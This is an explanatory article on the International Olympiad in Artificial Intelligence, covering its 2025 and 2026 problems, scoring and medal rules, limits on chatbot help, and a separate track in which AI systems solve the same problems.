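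Anyone who proposes a complete problem must include the baseline and the scoring code. For 2027, IOAI is also asking for more theoretical problems, including some that students would solve with pen and paper. These would suit students who understand the mathematics but are slower at programming.

IOAI's *AI Model Track* said the Astana problems would be "of a similar nature" to those set in Beijing in 2025, so the Beijing problems are a fair guide. IOAI has published all six with their data and reference solutions: Radar, Chicken Counting, Concepts, Restroom Icon Matching, Antique Painting Authentication and Pixel Efficiency. Judging by their titles, at least four were about images.

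#### Concepts

Concepts, a task from the first day in Beijing, was a guessing game in which the student's program gave the clues. According to *An IOAI solution repository* (2025), a collection of unofficial write-ups, each program received a target word, a list of words that included the target, and a list of possible hints such as "Box", "Weapon", "Society" and "Fire". It had to produce four sequences of up to ten hints.

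A language model on the grading server then received the hints and produced its ten best guesses. The score depended on whether the target was among them and on the confidence the model assigned to it. Students could use pretrained language models of their own if these had fewer than a billion parameters.

A simple first approach is to use embeddings to choose the hints closest in meaning to the target. This often fails because a hint that fits the target well can also fit many other words. Suppose the target is "candle" and the list also includes "volcano" and "oven". "Fire" suits all three. "Small" is further from "candle" in meaning, but it is more useful after "fire" because it makes "volcano" unlikely.

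A better program scores each hint by how well it separates the target from the other words. The student can go further by using a small language model as a stand-in for the one on the server. The program tries every hint, keeps the one that most increases the stand-in's confidence in the target, and repeats the process for each later hint. With 100 possible hints, choosing ten this way takes 955 trials. Testing every ordered sequence of ten would take about 6 × 10^19, which no computer could finish in six hours.

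Using a stand-in can also lead to mistakes, because a hint that works perfectly on a small model may depend on that model's quirks and fail on a different one. Students could reduce this risk by testing their hints on two different small models and keeping those that worked on both. They could also check their hints against the scores from the server.

The first approach in the write-up, credited to contestants from Australia and Brazil, earned about 16 points out of 100. Students could get some points with a fairly modest idea, as the organisers intend, but they needed several more ideas for a high score.

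#### Chicken Counting

Counting objects in pictures is a standard computer vision problem, and much depends on small decisions about the data. Suppose the training data are photographs of a farm, each labelled with the number of chickens, and the metric is the average difference between the predicted and true numbers.

The simplest baseline ignores the picture and always gives the same number. If five photographs contain 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 chickens, a program that always answers 40, the mean, is wrong by 24 chickens on average, while one that always answers 30, the median (middle value), is wrong by 22. The median is the best constant answer for this metric, but the mean would be best if the metric squared the errors.

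A natural approach is to train a model to draw a box around each chicken, then count the boxes. This works well when the birds stand apart. In a crowd, the model often draws several boxes around one chicken, so these programs usually delete boxes that overlap heavily. This removes duplicates, but also boxes around real chickens that stand behind one another.

For crowded pictures, a density map often works better because the network doesn't have to locate the exact boundaries between birds. The training data need a dot on each chicken, and the student spreads each dot into a small blur whose values add up to one. A neural network learns to produce such a map from the photograph, and the sum of the map's values is the estimated number of chickens.

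Students often shrink pictures to save memory, and it is especially easy to make the mistake of shrinking the density map in the same way, by averaging neighbouring values. Halving the map's width and height like this cuts the sum of its values to a quarter, so a photograph of 40 chickens is labelled as having ten. The program runs without an error message, and the student may spend an hour changing the network before noticing that the labels are wrong. Multiplying the shrunken map by four corrects the count.

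Students can make a similar mistake with augmentation, which means creating extra training examples by altering existing ones. Flipping a photograph doesn't change the number of chickens, but cropping it can remove some, so the student has to crop the density map too and add it up again. Careless cropping does less harm when the task is only to detect whether a picture contains a chicken, and students who learned the technique on such tasks may not think to check.

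### From simulation to a real robot

In the Team Challenge, teams instead write a program that makes a Galbot robot carry out a task. All teams had five hours for the simulation round, and the top ten moved on to physical robots.

According to IOAI, the Beijing olympiad also had a robot challenge, Future Factory, with a simulated stage and a final on Galbot robots. Students who had been there, including half of Kazakhstan's team, therefore already knew the format. Under the 2025 IOAI rules, team members sat together and could talk to one another but not to anyone outside the hall. They could divide the work, with one student handling the robot's movement, for example, and another its camera.

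A simulation simplifies the world, and programs can come to depend on the simplifications. For example, a simulation may give the program the exact position of every object, while a real robot has to estimate positions from its camera. If the camera points two degrees away from where the program assumes, an object a metre away will appear about 3.5 centimetres from its true position. A gripper with a centimetre of room on each side will then miss the object or knock it over.

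Delays cause similar errors. If a picture takes a tenth of a second to reach the program and become a command, a robot moving at half a metre per second will have travelled five centimetres by then. Friction, object weight and room lighting also differ from their simulated values, and they can change from one attempt to the next.

The gap between simulated and real performance grows with the number of steps. If each step of a ten-step task works 99% of the time in simulation, the simulated robot will complete the whole task about 90% of the time. If each step works 90% of the time on the real robot, the figure drops to 35%.

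Before they touch a robot, students can prepare for some of this by randomly varying the friction, lighting and camera angle in the simulation, so that the program has to work under many conditions. They can also make the program check its results, for example by having the robot look again after closing its gripper and try again if it missed the object. A robot that follows a fixed list of movements will continue even after a failed grasp. If each step in the example above allows one retry, and the retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 35% to 90%.

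Other robot contests have also moved to physical tests. eWeek's *AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 Tests Humanoid Robots in Real-World Settings* describes a contest in which finalists had to run their programs on a humanoid robot in Vienna. Its organiser, a robotics company in Shanghai, wanted to measure stability and the ability to adapt over long tasks, which simulations measure poorly.

Under the IOAI schedule, the top ten were to be announced on the evening of 4 August, with another contest round on 6 August. This left the finalists in Astana at most one full day and two evenings with the robots to make the change before the three-hour final. In that time, a team would have done better to measure the camera angle and the delay and correct for them than to rewrite its program.

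## How solutions are scored and medals awarded

The six problems of the Individual Contest in Astana varied widely. The first round covered audio, robots in a virtual environment and searching for words by meaning, according to AI Alliance. In the second round, students subtly altered pictures to make a computer vision model misread them, wrote a program to detect text produced by language models, and generated versions of the olympiad's logo.

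IOAI converts the result on each problem to a score from 0 to 100 and adds up the six scores, so a perfect total is 600. Adding up the raw results would make little sense, because an accuracy of 85% may be excellent on one problem and poor on another, and some metrics are not percentages.

IOAI's *Contest Rules* for 2026 cover the same three contests as in 2025 and include criteria for medals, trophies and awards. The formula and medal fractions below come from the 2025 rules, and some details may have differed in Astana. IOAI can also change details late. It added the 2025 medal criteria only in May, as announced in *Second version of the Contest Rules is here* (2025), and the final version of the 2025 rules is dated 3 August, a day after the Beijing olympiad began.

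### From a raw result to points

IOAI calculates the points for each submission with this formula:

normalised score = (submission − baseline) / (maximum − baseline) × 100

Here "submission" and "baseline" stand for the raw results of the student's solution and the baseline solution. The maximum is either 0.9 times the result of the organisers' near-optimal solution or the best result of any contestant, whichever is larger. If a problem has several parts, the organisers add the points for each part and round the sum to two decimal places.

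Suppose the metric is accuracy, the baseline reaches 60% and the organisers' solution reaches 95%. The maximum cannot be lower than 85.5%, which is nine-tenths of 95%. A student whose model reaches 85% will earn quite different scores depending on the best contestant's result.

| Best contestant's result | Maximum in the formula | Points for a result of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 85.5% or lower | 85.5% | 98.0 |
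| 90% | 90% | 83.3 |
| 97% | 97% | 67.6 |

The student's model is equally good in all three cases, but one much stronger rival can lower the student's score by 30 points. The student won't necessarily lose a medal as a result, because everyone else's points on that problem shrink by the same factor. But this does change how much the problem counts compared with the other five.

That can reverse the order of two students. Suppose Anna and Ben each solve two problems with a baseline of 60%, and the maximum on the second problem is 90%.

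| | Result on problem 1 | Result on problem 2 | Total if the maximum on problem 1 is 90% | Total if the maximum on problem 1 is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 85% | 70% | 116.7 | 99.1 |
| Ben | 75% | 79% | 113.3 | 102.8 |

Anna is ahead of Ben if the best contestant on the first problem reaches 90%. If that contestant reaches 98%, Ben overtakes her, even though Anna's and Ben's own results are the same. Anna's lead came from the first problem, where the higher top score means the same result earns fewer points.

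Problems with a wider spread of scores affect the final ranking more. If nearly everyone earns between 85 and 95 points on a problem, a weak solution scores only about ten points below a strong one. If two problems have the same maximum score and unrelated results, but the standard deviation is five points on one and 25 on the other, the second accounts for about 96% of the variance in combined scores.

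Under IOAI's formula, a student who beats the organisers' solution scores higher than one who only matches it. If IOAI always used the organisers' result as the maximum, students' points would depend only on their own work and not on their rivals' results. But if the organisers had missed a good idea, many students might reach 100 points, and the problem would no longer separate the best of them.

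The factor of 0.9 helps when a problem is too hard for everyone. In the example above, if nobody does better, a student can earn full marks at 85.5%, which closes about 73% of the gap between the baseline and the organisers' solution.

The nine-tenths factor works less well when the baseline is strong. If the baseline reaches 90% and the organisers' solution 95%, nine-tenths of the organisers' result is 85.5%, which is below the baseline. The best contestant's result then sets the maximum, however small the improvement on the baseline. A student who reaches 90.5% could earn 100 points if nobody does better.

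The formula also works only if a higher raw result is better. For a problem like counting chickens, where the natural metric is average error, the organisers must first convert the error into a number that rises as the error falls.

### The scoreboard and the final score

In Beijing, students could estimate their points during the contest by putting the validation results they saw into the formula. If the baseline was 60% and the best result shown was 90%, a student at 85% could calculate a provisional score of at most 83.3. The exact score also depended on the organisers' result, which the scoreboard did not show. The estimate could fall during the round if someone else submitted a better model, even if the student's own stayed the same.

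People outside the hall could follow a live public scoreboard, which contestants could not see. It also used the validation set, so its rankings were provisional. After the contest, team leaders received the final test-set scores on paper, both as raw results and as points. IOAI advised them not to share the scores with other teams until the closing ceremony.

Choosing the version with the best validation score can even lower a student's final result. For example, a student working on the leaf photographs might have a validation set of 100 pictures and a model that is right 82% of the time. The student might then try 20 variants with different brightness and contrast settings, and every one might be slightly worse than the original, right only 79% of the time in the long run.

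As before, luck raises the best score among the 20 variants to about 87% on average, well above that variant's true level, so the student keeps it instead of the original model.

| Version | Validation set | Test set | Final points (baseline 60%, maximum 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82% | 82% | 73.3 |
| Luckiest of 20 variants | 87% | 79% | 63.3 |

The student spent time on 20 variants and lost ten points, though the same choice looked like a gain of almost 17 points on the scoreboard.

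On a validation set of 100 photographs, a gain of one percentage point comes from a single picture, so it is weak evidence by itself. Students can also test each version on labelled training data they have set aside. With 400 photographs instead of 100, the typical chance error falls from about four points to two. A version that does better on both sets is more likely to be a real improvement, particularly if there is a good reason to expect the change to help.

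In Beijing, students also saw the result for each test case in the validation data. This could help them find errors in their programs, but it made it easier to write special rules that worked on those cases and would fail on new ones. Trying to access the test data itself counted as cheating, and IOAI could disqualify a contestant for it.

### Translation and appeals

A student can also lose points by misunderstanding what a problem asks for. For example, if a translator confuses two similar metrics, the student could spend hours improving the wrong one.

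Under the 2025 rules, team leaders began translating three hours before each round, an hour later than in the Astana schedule. In Beijing, leaders worked on the host's laptops, which could access only a translation website. If the website did not support their language, the organisers gave them a GPT-4 translation to edit.

Leaders whose students spoke the same language could work together on translations, which probably helped Russian-speaking teams in particular. Leaders had to keep to the English text without adding hints. Contestants received the English original on screen and all the translations on paper, so those who knew more than one language could compare versions.

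IOAI gave every team leader all the translations as soon as the contest began and published them afterwards, so anyone who could read the language could check a rival team's text for hints. A team that had added hints would face a penalty.

Team leaders could appeal a score, but contestants could not do so directly. In Beijing, leaders could appeal Individual Contest scores from the end of each round until 11:00 on 7 August, and Team Challenge scores for an hour after the round ended.

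The International Jury decides on appeals. Under the regulations, its members come from the Scientific Committee and affiliated experts (IOAI, 2025). They know the problems well, which helps when an appeal is about a technical detail of the scoring, but some of them may have to judge a mistake made by their own committee.

When reviewing an appeal, the jury can ask the leader for more information or arrange a meeting, sometimes with the contestant as well. Leaders have some reason not to make speculative appeals, because the jury can lower a score as well as raise it and does not accept repeated appeals on the same issue.

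A successful appeal can also affect other students. In the first example, if an appeal raises another contestant's result to 97%, above the previous best of 90%, the student with 85% drops from 83.3 points to 67.6. Even a correction that does not change the best result can move one student above a medal threshold and another below it.

In 2026, teams could try some of this before they travelled. From 1 to 17 July, IOAI accepted feedback and appeals about the At-home round, including on translation, the contest platform and the results. The Scientific Committee was due to meet on 20 July, and IOAI planned to review the appeals with member countries on 22 July. That left almost two weeks to fix any faults before the first round in Astana.

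### Medals, honourable mentions and trophies

No fixed number of points guarantees a medal, because the problems are harder in some years than in others. IOAI instead sets each threshold at the highest score that gives medals to at least a certain fraction of the contestants:

- at least one-twelfth receive gold;
- at least one-quarter receive gold or silver;
- at least half receive gold, silver or bronze.

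The medal shares are minimums, so the organisers round up. NTU counted 284 contestants in Beijing, who won 24 gold, 47 silver and 71 bronze medals. The totals were exactly the minimums: one-twelfth of contestants for gold (23.7, rounded up to 24), one-quarter for gold and silver combined (71), and half for all medals (142).

TÜBİTAK counted 473 students in Astana. With that number, the same fractions give at least 40 golds, at least 119 golds and silvers combined, and at least 237 medals in total. If nobody tied at a threshold, there would be 40 gold, 79 silver and 118 bronze medals.

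The real numbers may be slightly lower, because students in GAITE do not count towards the medal fractions. The seven GAITE countries had at most 28 students in total. If the 473 includes all 28, then 445 students competed for medals, and the three minimums fall to 38, 112 and 223. GAITE applies the same fractions to its own contestants for its three award levels.

Other science olympiads divide their medals in much the same way. The 2025 informatics olympiad had 330 contestants and awarded 28 gold, 55 silver and 82 bronze medals, according to IOI Statistics. Those numbers match the same three fractions.

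Ties can push the number of medals above the minimum, since students with the same score receive the same medal. This matters more at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where students earn whole points up to a total of 42 and many tie. *IMO medal boundaries* describes a 2015 suggestion to separate tied students by the sum of the squares of their scores on individual problems, which would favour a student with a few excellent solutions over one with several average ones. IOAI has less need for such a rule because it calculates scores to two decimal places.

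The margins between medals can still be tiny. At the first IOAI, in 2024, the organisers gave medals to whole teams. One of Singapore's teams won gold with 64.86 points, while one of Hungary's won silver with 64.69, according to IOAI's *2024 Results & awards*.

IOAI switched to individual medals in 2025 to strengthen the olympiad's reputation and reflect each participant's abilities more accurately, according to IOAI's *USA Artificial Intelligence AI Team Members Earned 3 Silver Medals* (2025). Under the old system, a strong student in a weak team could receive no medal, and a weak student in a strong team could receive gold.

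A contestant who misses a medal can still receive an honourable mention if, in at least one of the two rounds, fewer than half of the contestants scored higher. In a field of 473, a student could qualify by finishing 237th in one round, even if they came last in the other.

Batyr Yerdenov, the only member of Kazakhstan's 2025 team without a medal, received an honourable mention. Under IOAI's rules, honourable mentions depend only on scores, though Korzhumbayev attributes Yerdenov's to "outstanding effort and team spirit".

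The three contestants with the highest totals also receive trophies. The top three in Astana were Artem Gorokhov of Russia, Dauzhan Beketov of Kazakhstan and Shao Zixi of China, according to Safin.

The three best teams in the Team Challenge receive trophies, and teams from GAITE are eligible. According to Safin, the 2026 challenge also gave special awards to New Zealand for the best demonstration, Hong Kong for the most creative robot design, and Brazil for its use of AI in robotics.

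### Why country rankings disagree

The 2025 rules include no medal, trophy or title for the best country in the Individual Contest. News outlets and national organisations still rank countries by their students' medals. AI Alliance, for example, calls Russia the "overall champion" in Astana, with China second and Poland third.

IOAI publishes results by country, and its page on the Beijing problems refers to "official medal tables and country results". The medals are therefore official, but there is no agreed way to turn them into a ranking.

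Kazakhstan's rank in Beijing depended on how ties were broken. Its students won three gold, one silver and three bronze medals. In the "unofficial medal standings" in El.kz's *Kazakh school students win 7 medals at International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*, Kazakhstan shared second place with Poland, India and Vietnam because all four had three golds. Astana Hub reported the same position. Another table broke ties by silver and then bronze medals, which put Poland and India ahead and Kazakhstan joint fourth with Vietnam.

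Other reasonable methods give still more answers:

| Method | Kazakhstan's place in 2025 | Countries level with Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medals only | Joint second | India, Poland, Vietnam |
| Gold, then silver, then bronze | Joint fourth | Vietnam |
| Total medals | Joint third | China, Poland, Singapore, Vietnam |
| Three points for gold, two for silver, one for bronze | Joint fourth | India, Romania, Vietnam |
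| Share of contestants who won a medal | Joint seventh | China, Poland, Singapore, Vietnam |

Ranking countries by golds alone ignores most of the medals. Singapore won two golds and five silvers in Beijing, which puts it behind Kazakhstan by golds but ahead if a gold is worth three points and a silver two. Counting all medals equally is also flawed, because it makes a bronze worth as much as a gold.

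Total medals also favour countries that bring eight students over those that bring four. Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia each had four contestants in Beijing, and all 16 won medals. These countries had a higher share of medallists than Kazakhstan but could not have matched its total of seven. However, a country can raise its share by leaving its weaker students at home.

Teams can also be ranked by their members' total points instead of by medals. The Caspian Post's *Kyrgyz Schoolboy Wins Bronze at International AI Olympiad in China* reports that Kyrgyzstan's four students scored 537 points together, which put them 45th of 73 teams. This method credits students who narrowly miss a medal, and it favours teams whose members are all fairly good. Four students with 250 points each would beat a team with one student on 500 and three on 100, although the second team might well have the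 only gold medal.

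## AI help for contestants and the separate contest for AI models

IOAI contestants write AI programs as their solutions, often building on pretrained language or image models, so the organisers can't ban AI entirely. IOAI instead restricts chatbots and coding assistants that could write the solutions for the students.

In May 2025 IOAI planned to give contestants in Beijing ChatGPT 4o, then the standard model in OpenAI's chatbot. Students could use it to find bugs, improve their code and ask questions. IOAI excluded DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that works through a problem at length before answering, and anything more advanced, because it considered them too powerful for the contest's educational aims.

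By August the organisers had settled on a weaker model than GPT-4o. The final 2025 IOAI rules gave contestants GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and cheaper, and capped each query at 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text), or about 3,000 English words. A student could paste in a function and its error message, but probably not a long notebook together with the full problem statement.

IOAI banned every other chatbot and coding assistant. It also left out software libraries that automatically choose a model or tune its settings, because these can do much of a student's work without a chatbot.

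A weak chatbot mostly saves time on routine programming. It can explain an error message or supply the name of a function, and it can answer in many languages, which helps students who read English documentation slowly. It is less useful when the program runs but the idea behind it is wrong. For example, a student who shrinks the density map incorrectly in the chicken problem sees no error message, and has to suspect the labels before knowing what to ask the chatbot.

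IOAI put the limits on language models and websites for Astana in the technical appendix to the 2026 rules, which was on the agenda for its 30 June meeting with member countries. The Beijing arrangement may have carried over, but it is uncertain whether the students in Astana had a chatbot or, if they did, which one.

The organisers have to reconsider this limit every year. GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024, and a small model from 2026 may well be stronger than the DeepSeek R1 that IOAI excluded in 2025. If OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o-mini, IOAI will have to find an equally weak replacement.

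Other contests avoid the problem by banning AI help entirely. The Australian Maths Trust's *2026 AIO Coordinator Instruction Sheet* (2026) required supervisors at Australia's 2026 informatics olympiad to make sure students used no AI tools, including those in their code editors. A complete ban is easier to supervise because any chatbot on a student's screen breaks the rules.

### How IOAI enforces the limits

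In Beijing, the organisers enforced the rules mainly by controlling the room and the network. Students worked on the organisers' laptops, which could open only a short list of websites. They could read these sites but could not log in or post questions. They had to leave phones, earphones, calculators and storage devices outside. Staff wrote down anything suspicious, and the Scientific Committee could compare their notes with the screen recordings before deciding whether to disqualify someone.

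Before the olympiad, IOAI removed two sites from the list of websites contestants could use: GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and Stack Overflow, where they answer each other's questions. The first round continues the At-home problems, so a student could have written code at home over several weeks, with any AI tool, and then copied it from GitHub in the contest hall. IOAI also turned down a request for access to an online archive of research papers, because some papers contain code and the organisers thought six hours was too little time to read papers properly.

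Team leaders need separate rules because they see the problems hours before the students do. In Beijing they signed a confidentiality agreement and gave up their phones and laptops while they translated. Contestants could keep their phones until the round began. In Astana, translation started four hours before the contest, and a leader with a phone could have sent a student the problems in that time. The leaders got their phones back after the round had begun, when the students no longer had theirs.

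Contestants also take an oath to compete honestly, which includes a promise of "collaborating ethically with AI".

None of this helps much with online selection rounds, where students work at home. IOAI's list of topics for member countries in June 2026 included a proctoring app, LateranAI, which suggests some interest in remote supervision. In Kazakhstan, the online round of AI Olymp cut more than 500 applicants to 40.

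Online cheating is unlikely to change who represents Kazakhstan, but it could be quite unfair to lower-ranked students. Suppose ten of the 40 places in the final had gone to students who relied on a strong chatbot. An honest student who belonged in the top eight would still have qualified easily, and the supervised final would probably have exposed the ten. But the honest students ranked 31st to 40th would have missed the final and any chance of a medal.

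### The AI Models Track

An entry in the AI Models Track, also called IOAI², consisted of a model and the software that let it write and run code and submit the results. Entrants ran both on their own computers and did not have to travel to Astana.

IOAI's published rules for the track allowed any organisation to enter up to three systems, of which at most one could use a model that was closed to the public. The first entry was free, and IOAI's sponsors also got a second free entry. Each further entry cost 25,000 euros.

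IOAI let companies with more than 500 employees register each business unit under a vice-president as a separate organisation, so one company could enter well over three systems. At a university, each lab counted as one organisation. IOAI extended the registration deadline from 15 July to 27 July, eight days before the first round.

The contest had two six-hour windows, on 4 and 6 August. At the start of each student round, the entrants were to receive the same three problems through Kaggle. A person could start an AI system with a short prompt from IOAI and, if the system stopped by itself, enter a second standard prompt telling it to continue. People could watch the output and restart a failed service, but they could not correct the code, suggest an idea or submit a solution.

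Each system could make up to 50 submissions per problem. Kaggle ran the submitted code on standard machines with one GPU, so a company could not raise its score by running its final solution on better hardware, but it could use as much hardware as it liked to find that solution. In the time a student with one GPU runs 36 ten-minute experiments, a company with 100 GPUs can run 3,600 and submit only the most promising.

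| | Students | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Time and problems | Three problems in each of two six-hour rounds | The same |
| Hardware while working | A laptop and one GPU, under the 2025 rules | Anything the entrant can pay for |
| Outside help | One weak chatbot and a few websites, under the 2025 rules | Internet access and other tools, which the entrant must declare |
| Best result used for scoring | The best student's, or 0.9 times the organisers' if that is higher | The best AI system's |
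| Published result | Medals and awards under the student's own name | A percentile, under the entrant's name or a pseudonym |

Entrants had to declare whether their system had used the internet, search tools, several agents at once or prompts written by people. IOAI also expected them to publish how long each solution took, how many tokens the system read and wrote, and what it cost in dollars. These figures would help to distinguish between systems with equal scores.

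Within 30 minutes of the end of each day, the model itself had to write a short report on its approach to each problem. IOAI promised to publish these reports.

### Scores, checks and missing results

The two scoring systems make it hard to compare AI systems with students. Suppose the baseline on a problem is 60%, the student maximum is 90% and the best AI system reaches 98%. A student at 90% gets 100 points, but an AI system with the same result gets 78.9, because its points depend on the other AI systems' results.

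IOAI then planned to publish only a percentile for each system, which hides more information. Four systems scoring 96, 95, 94 and 93 points would get the same percentiles as four scoring 96, 60, 30 and 5. An entrant could choose the cheapest system and lose almost nothing in the first case, but doing so could be a serious mistake in the second. IOAI reserved for itself any comparison with students, which it said it would state "in bounded form".

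Companies could not withdraw after a bad result. After seeing their percentiles, they had 48 hours to choose whether to appear under their own name, with a check by the jury, or under a pseudonym. This keeps weak results in the ranking, but readers may not learn whose they are. If mostly successful companies use their names, the named entries will make AI systems look better than the full ranking does.

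To pass the check, an entrant had to give the jury a timestamped record of what the system had read, written and run. IOAI treated these records as confidential. It limited awards to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and publicly available models, because the jury can try to reproduce their results. A company's internal model could get a percentile but no award. Each entrant could nominate one person to the track's jury, subject to IOAI's approval, but the Scientific Committee and the Board made the binding decisions.

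IOAI allowed three weeks from 10 August for further submissions from the entrants and the public. It then allowed up to a week each for a technical report, the jury's review and the Board's approval. On that schedule, the ranking should have appeared by about 21 September.

More than ten weeks after the planned date, the results of the contest for AI models, including the ranking, the costs and any comparison with students, do not appear to have been published. In early December, IOAI's home page had photographs and videos from Astana and news of the Singapore olympiad, but nothing about the results. There is no public list of entrants. In July IOAI wrote that "several major AI labs" had expressed interest, but this did not commit them to taking part.

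The 2026 problems are now public, so other researchers can test AI models on them without waiting for IOAI. A model trained after the problems came out may have had solutions in its training data, so the fairest test would use models whose training ended before 4 August.

### AI systems in other student contests

Results from other olympiads give some idea of what to expect. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Google's AI systems scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for silver, and 35 in 2025, enough for gold. The 2025 system wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit.

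Publicly available models were much weaker then. Researchers tested three of them on the 2025 problems, and none scored more than 13 points, short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*.

That changed within little more than a year. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports perfect scores on the 2026 mathematics, physics and informatics olympiad problems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The team's published software coordinates several AI sessions that solve the problem and check the work. A single session can build on an early mistake, or misread a problem and solve an easier one, and a second session is more likely to notice such errors than the one that made them.

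In informatics, OpenAI's system came sixth against 330 students in 2025, under the same limits of five hours and 50 submissions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. A year later, Vals AI, which tests AI models, gave the best models 18 problems from three years of the informatics olympiad, and both Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Both models were trained before the 2026 problems came out, so they could not have memorised those solutions.

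#### What repeated attempts measure

A model can get a high score whether it usually finds the answer on its first attempt or only after several. In *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), models reached medal scores on past programming contests even though their first attempts often failed.

A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50, if the attempts are independent. They rarely are, since a model that misunderstands a problem once will often do so again, but the effect can still be large. With a limit of 50 submissions, results therefore depend on the number of attempts as well as on skill.

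Stronger models need this help less. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals for university students, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. According to OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), the first submission was correct on 11 problems and the hardest took nine submissions, for a total of 20.

Extra submissions work somewhat differently at the IOAI than at the informatics olympiad, where a program either passes a test or fails it. An IOAI solution can almost always improve a little. An AI system that submits 50 versions and keeps the best may be choosing the luckiest one, as a student can with the leaf photographs. The hidden test set should remove most of that advantage.

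#### Parts of an exam that AI tests omit

Some claims that AI systems perform at medal level are based on only part of the exam that students take. *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad* (2025) tests models on astronomy problems from 2022 to 2025. It omits the observation exam, which requires telescopes or star charts and is typically worth 150 of the 600 points.

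Models also do better in some subjects than in others. *ScienceArena* (2026) covers 13 physics, chemistry and biology contests, and the best models reached medal scores on several of them. Models still struggled with chemistry and with staying consistent through long problems, and many of their errors came from misreading figures. Such misreading may matter less at the IOAI, even though many of its problems use images. The AI system writes a program that learns from the images, so it can score well without interpreting each one correctly itself.

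#### Evidence from machine learning

IOAI problems require contestants to run experiments and decide what to try next, unlike mathematics and informatics problems, which have a right answer. The nearest comparison is a machine-learning contest that OpenAI ran. According to *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the vast majority of people who submitted solutions mentioned using coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code with little supervision.

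The agents helped entrants set up experiments, understand unfamiliar code and try risky ideas that would previously have taken too long. They also caused new problems with submissions and scoring. The contest measured people and agents together, and its sponsor provided a million dollars' worth of computing, so the results don't show how well an agent would have done alone or with one GPU.

Still, the best current AI systems would probably do very well on the students' problems in Astana. The problems are short, the systems get a score soon after each attempt, and the programming is much easier for them than for most students. Without the track's results, it is harder to guess whether they would beat the best students on every problem, or how much that would cost.

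### Does the contest still have a point?

Some organisers of other contests think strong AI can ruin a competition. At LakeCTF, a computer-security contest at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, contestants break into specially prepared programs to find hidden text. In *The no-LLM policy*, LakeCTF bans all language models, including automatic code completion.

It argues that if everyone may use AI, the best way to win is to build a better system of AI agents, and contestants gain little by learning security. It also argues that beginners lose interest when others get the answer from a chatbot in one attempt, that problem writers lose interest too, and that the contest eventually ends.

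The argument can continue even if the IOAI's organisers enforce a ban on strong AI. Students would spend months learning to do by hand what a machine does better, in a field that is about building such machines. The ban would protect the ranking, but it would also make the skill being ranked look out of date.

IOAI replies that the contest is for education, which is why it excluded strong models in 2025. It kept the AI Models Track separate to protect the students' contest. The track's rules also include the bolder claim that AI models "will never overshadow human capabilities, resilience and ingenuity".

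As a prediction about contest scores, that statement is already wrong in other subjects, since a student can at best equal an AI model's perfect score in mathematics or informatics. The educational reply does not depend on that prediction. Nobody needed the chicken-counting programs that students wrote in Beijing, and the organisers already had a solution. The students wrote the programs to learn how, and they still learn this if a machine can write a better one.

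LakeCTF's worry about contestants winning through AI agents also matters less in a supervised hall. It applies much more to online rounds and to practice at home, where a student can ask for a complete solution and learn very little from it. That student will do badly in the hall, so ambitious students have a reason to practise properly, but those who never expect to reach the final have less reason to.

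The evidence is mixed on whether strong AI discourages students from competing. The IOAI's field more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, while AI systems were improving rapidly, so strong AI has not driven students away so far. But much of that growth came from new countries joining, which could hide a loss of interest elsewhere. Chess has remained popular in the decades since computers overtook the best players. But few people learn chess to get a job, whereas many students probably enter an AI olympiad partly with a career in mind.

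#### Harder problems are not a solution

The organisers could try to write problems that AI systems can't solve. IOAI looks for problems with "hammer resistance", which means that a student can't win with a standard program, but an AI agent can also adapt its program to the problem.

Some features that make a problem good for students also make it easier for an AI agent. Short running times let the agent try many versions. It can use partial points to see which changes help and improve step by step, without working out the whole solution first. If IOAI removed these features, students would spend more of their six hours waiting and would learn less from each attempt.

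IOAI has called for pen-and-paper problems in 2027 but has not linked the call to AI. Working on paper would make cheating easier to prevent, because students wouldn't need a computer, but it would not make the problems difficult for AI systems that already get full marks at the mathematical olympiad.

IOAI's second educational argument for the track is that students can learn from the AI systems. A student who spent two hours on a problem in Astana could read a model's report on the same problem and find an idea they had missed. This is a good use of the track, and it would work even if the AI systems beat every student. However, students can only do this if IOAI publishes the reports, which it does not appear to have done.

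### What a medal measures

A medal shows that a student finished in roughly the top half of the field on unfamiliar problems, under supervision and with little AI help. An AI system's score on the same problems doesn't change that, just as a mental arithmetic test still shows which students can multiply even though calculators are faster.

AI progress does affect how useful the skill will be. Writing standard code quickly is probably worth less than it was in 2024. Parameter Golf suggests that an agent can now do much of the work of setting up an experiment, which lets more people take part but also makes the ability to set one up less rare.

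Other parts of the skill may keep their value for longer. Someone who works with agents still has to notice that a rise from 82% to 87% on 100 photographs could be luck, or that a program is training on wrong labels. An agent can produce 50 versions in an afternoon, so a person who can't judge them may choose a bad one faster. For topics marked as practical, IOAI's syllabus already asks students to know when and how to use a method, but not every detail of how it works. But AI systems are getting better at these judgements, so the advantage may not last.

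Kirill Labzin, who won gold for Russia in Astana, said the problems required new ideas and unusual methods (Ананьева, 2026, *Российские школьники поделились впечатлениями от победы на олимпиаде по ИИ* [Russian school students on winning the AI olympiad]). His account fits the organisers' aims, but it doesn't show whether an AI system would have found the same ideas. The problems may have felt new to a student but resembled thousands of examples in a model's training data.

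IOAI could test how closely the two kinds of ability are correlated by giving the same students two equally difficult practice rounds, one with a weak chatbot and one with the strongest AI agents available. The more similar the students' rankings in the two rounds, the better evidence a medal would be of how well they work with AI.

Such a test might fail if agents are strong enough for every student to submit a nearly perfect solution, because the small remaining differences would come mostly from chance. The organisers would need longer, less clearly defined problems to tell the students apart, and those would be difficult to fit into six hours.

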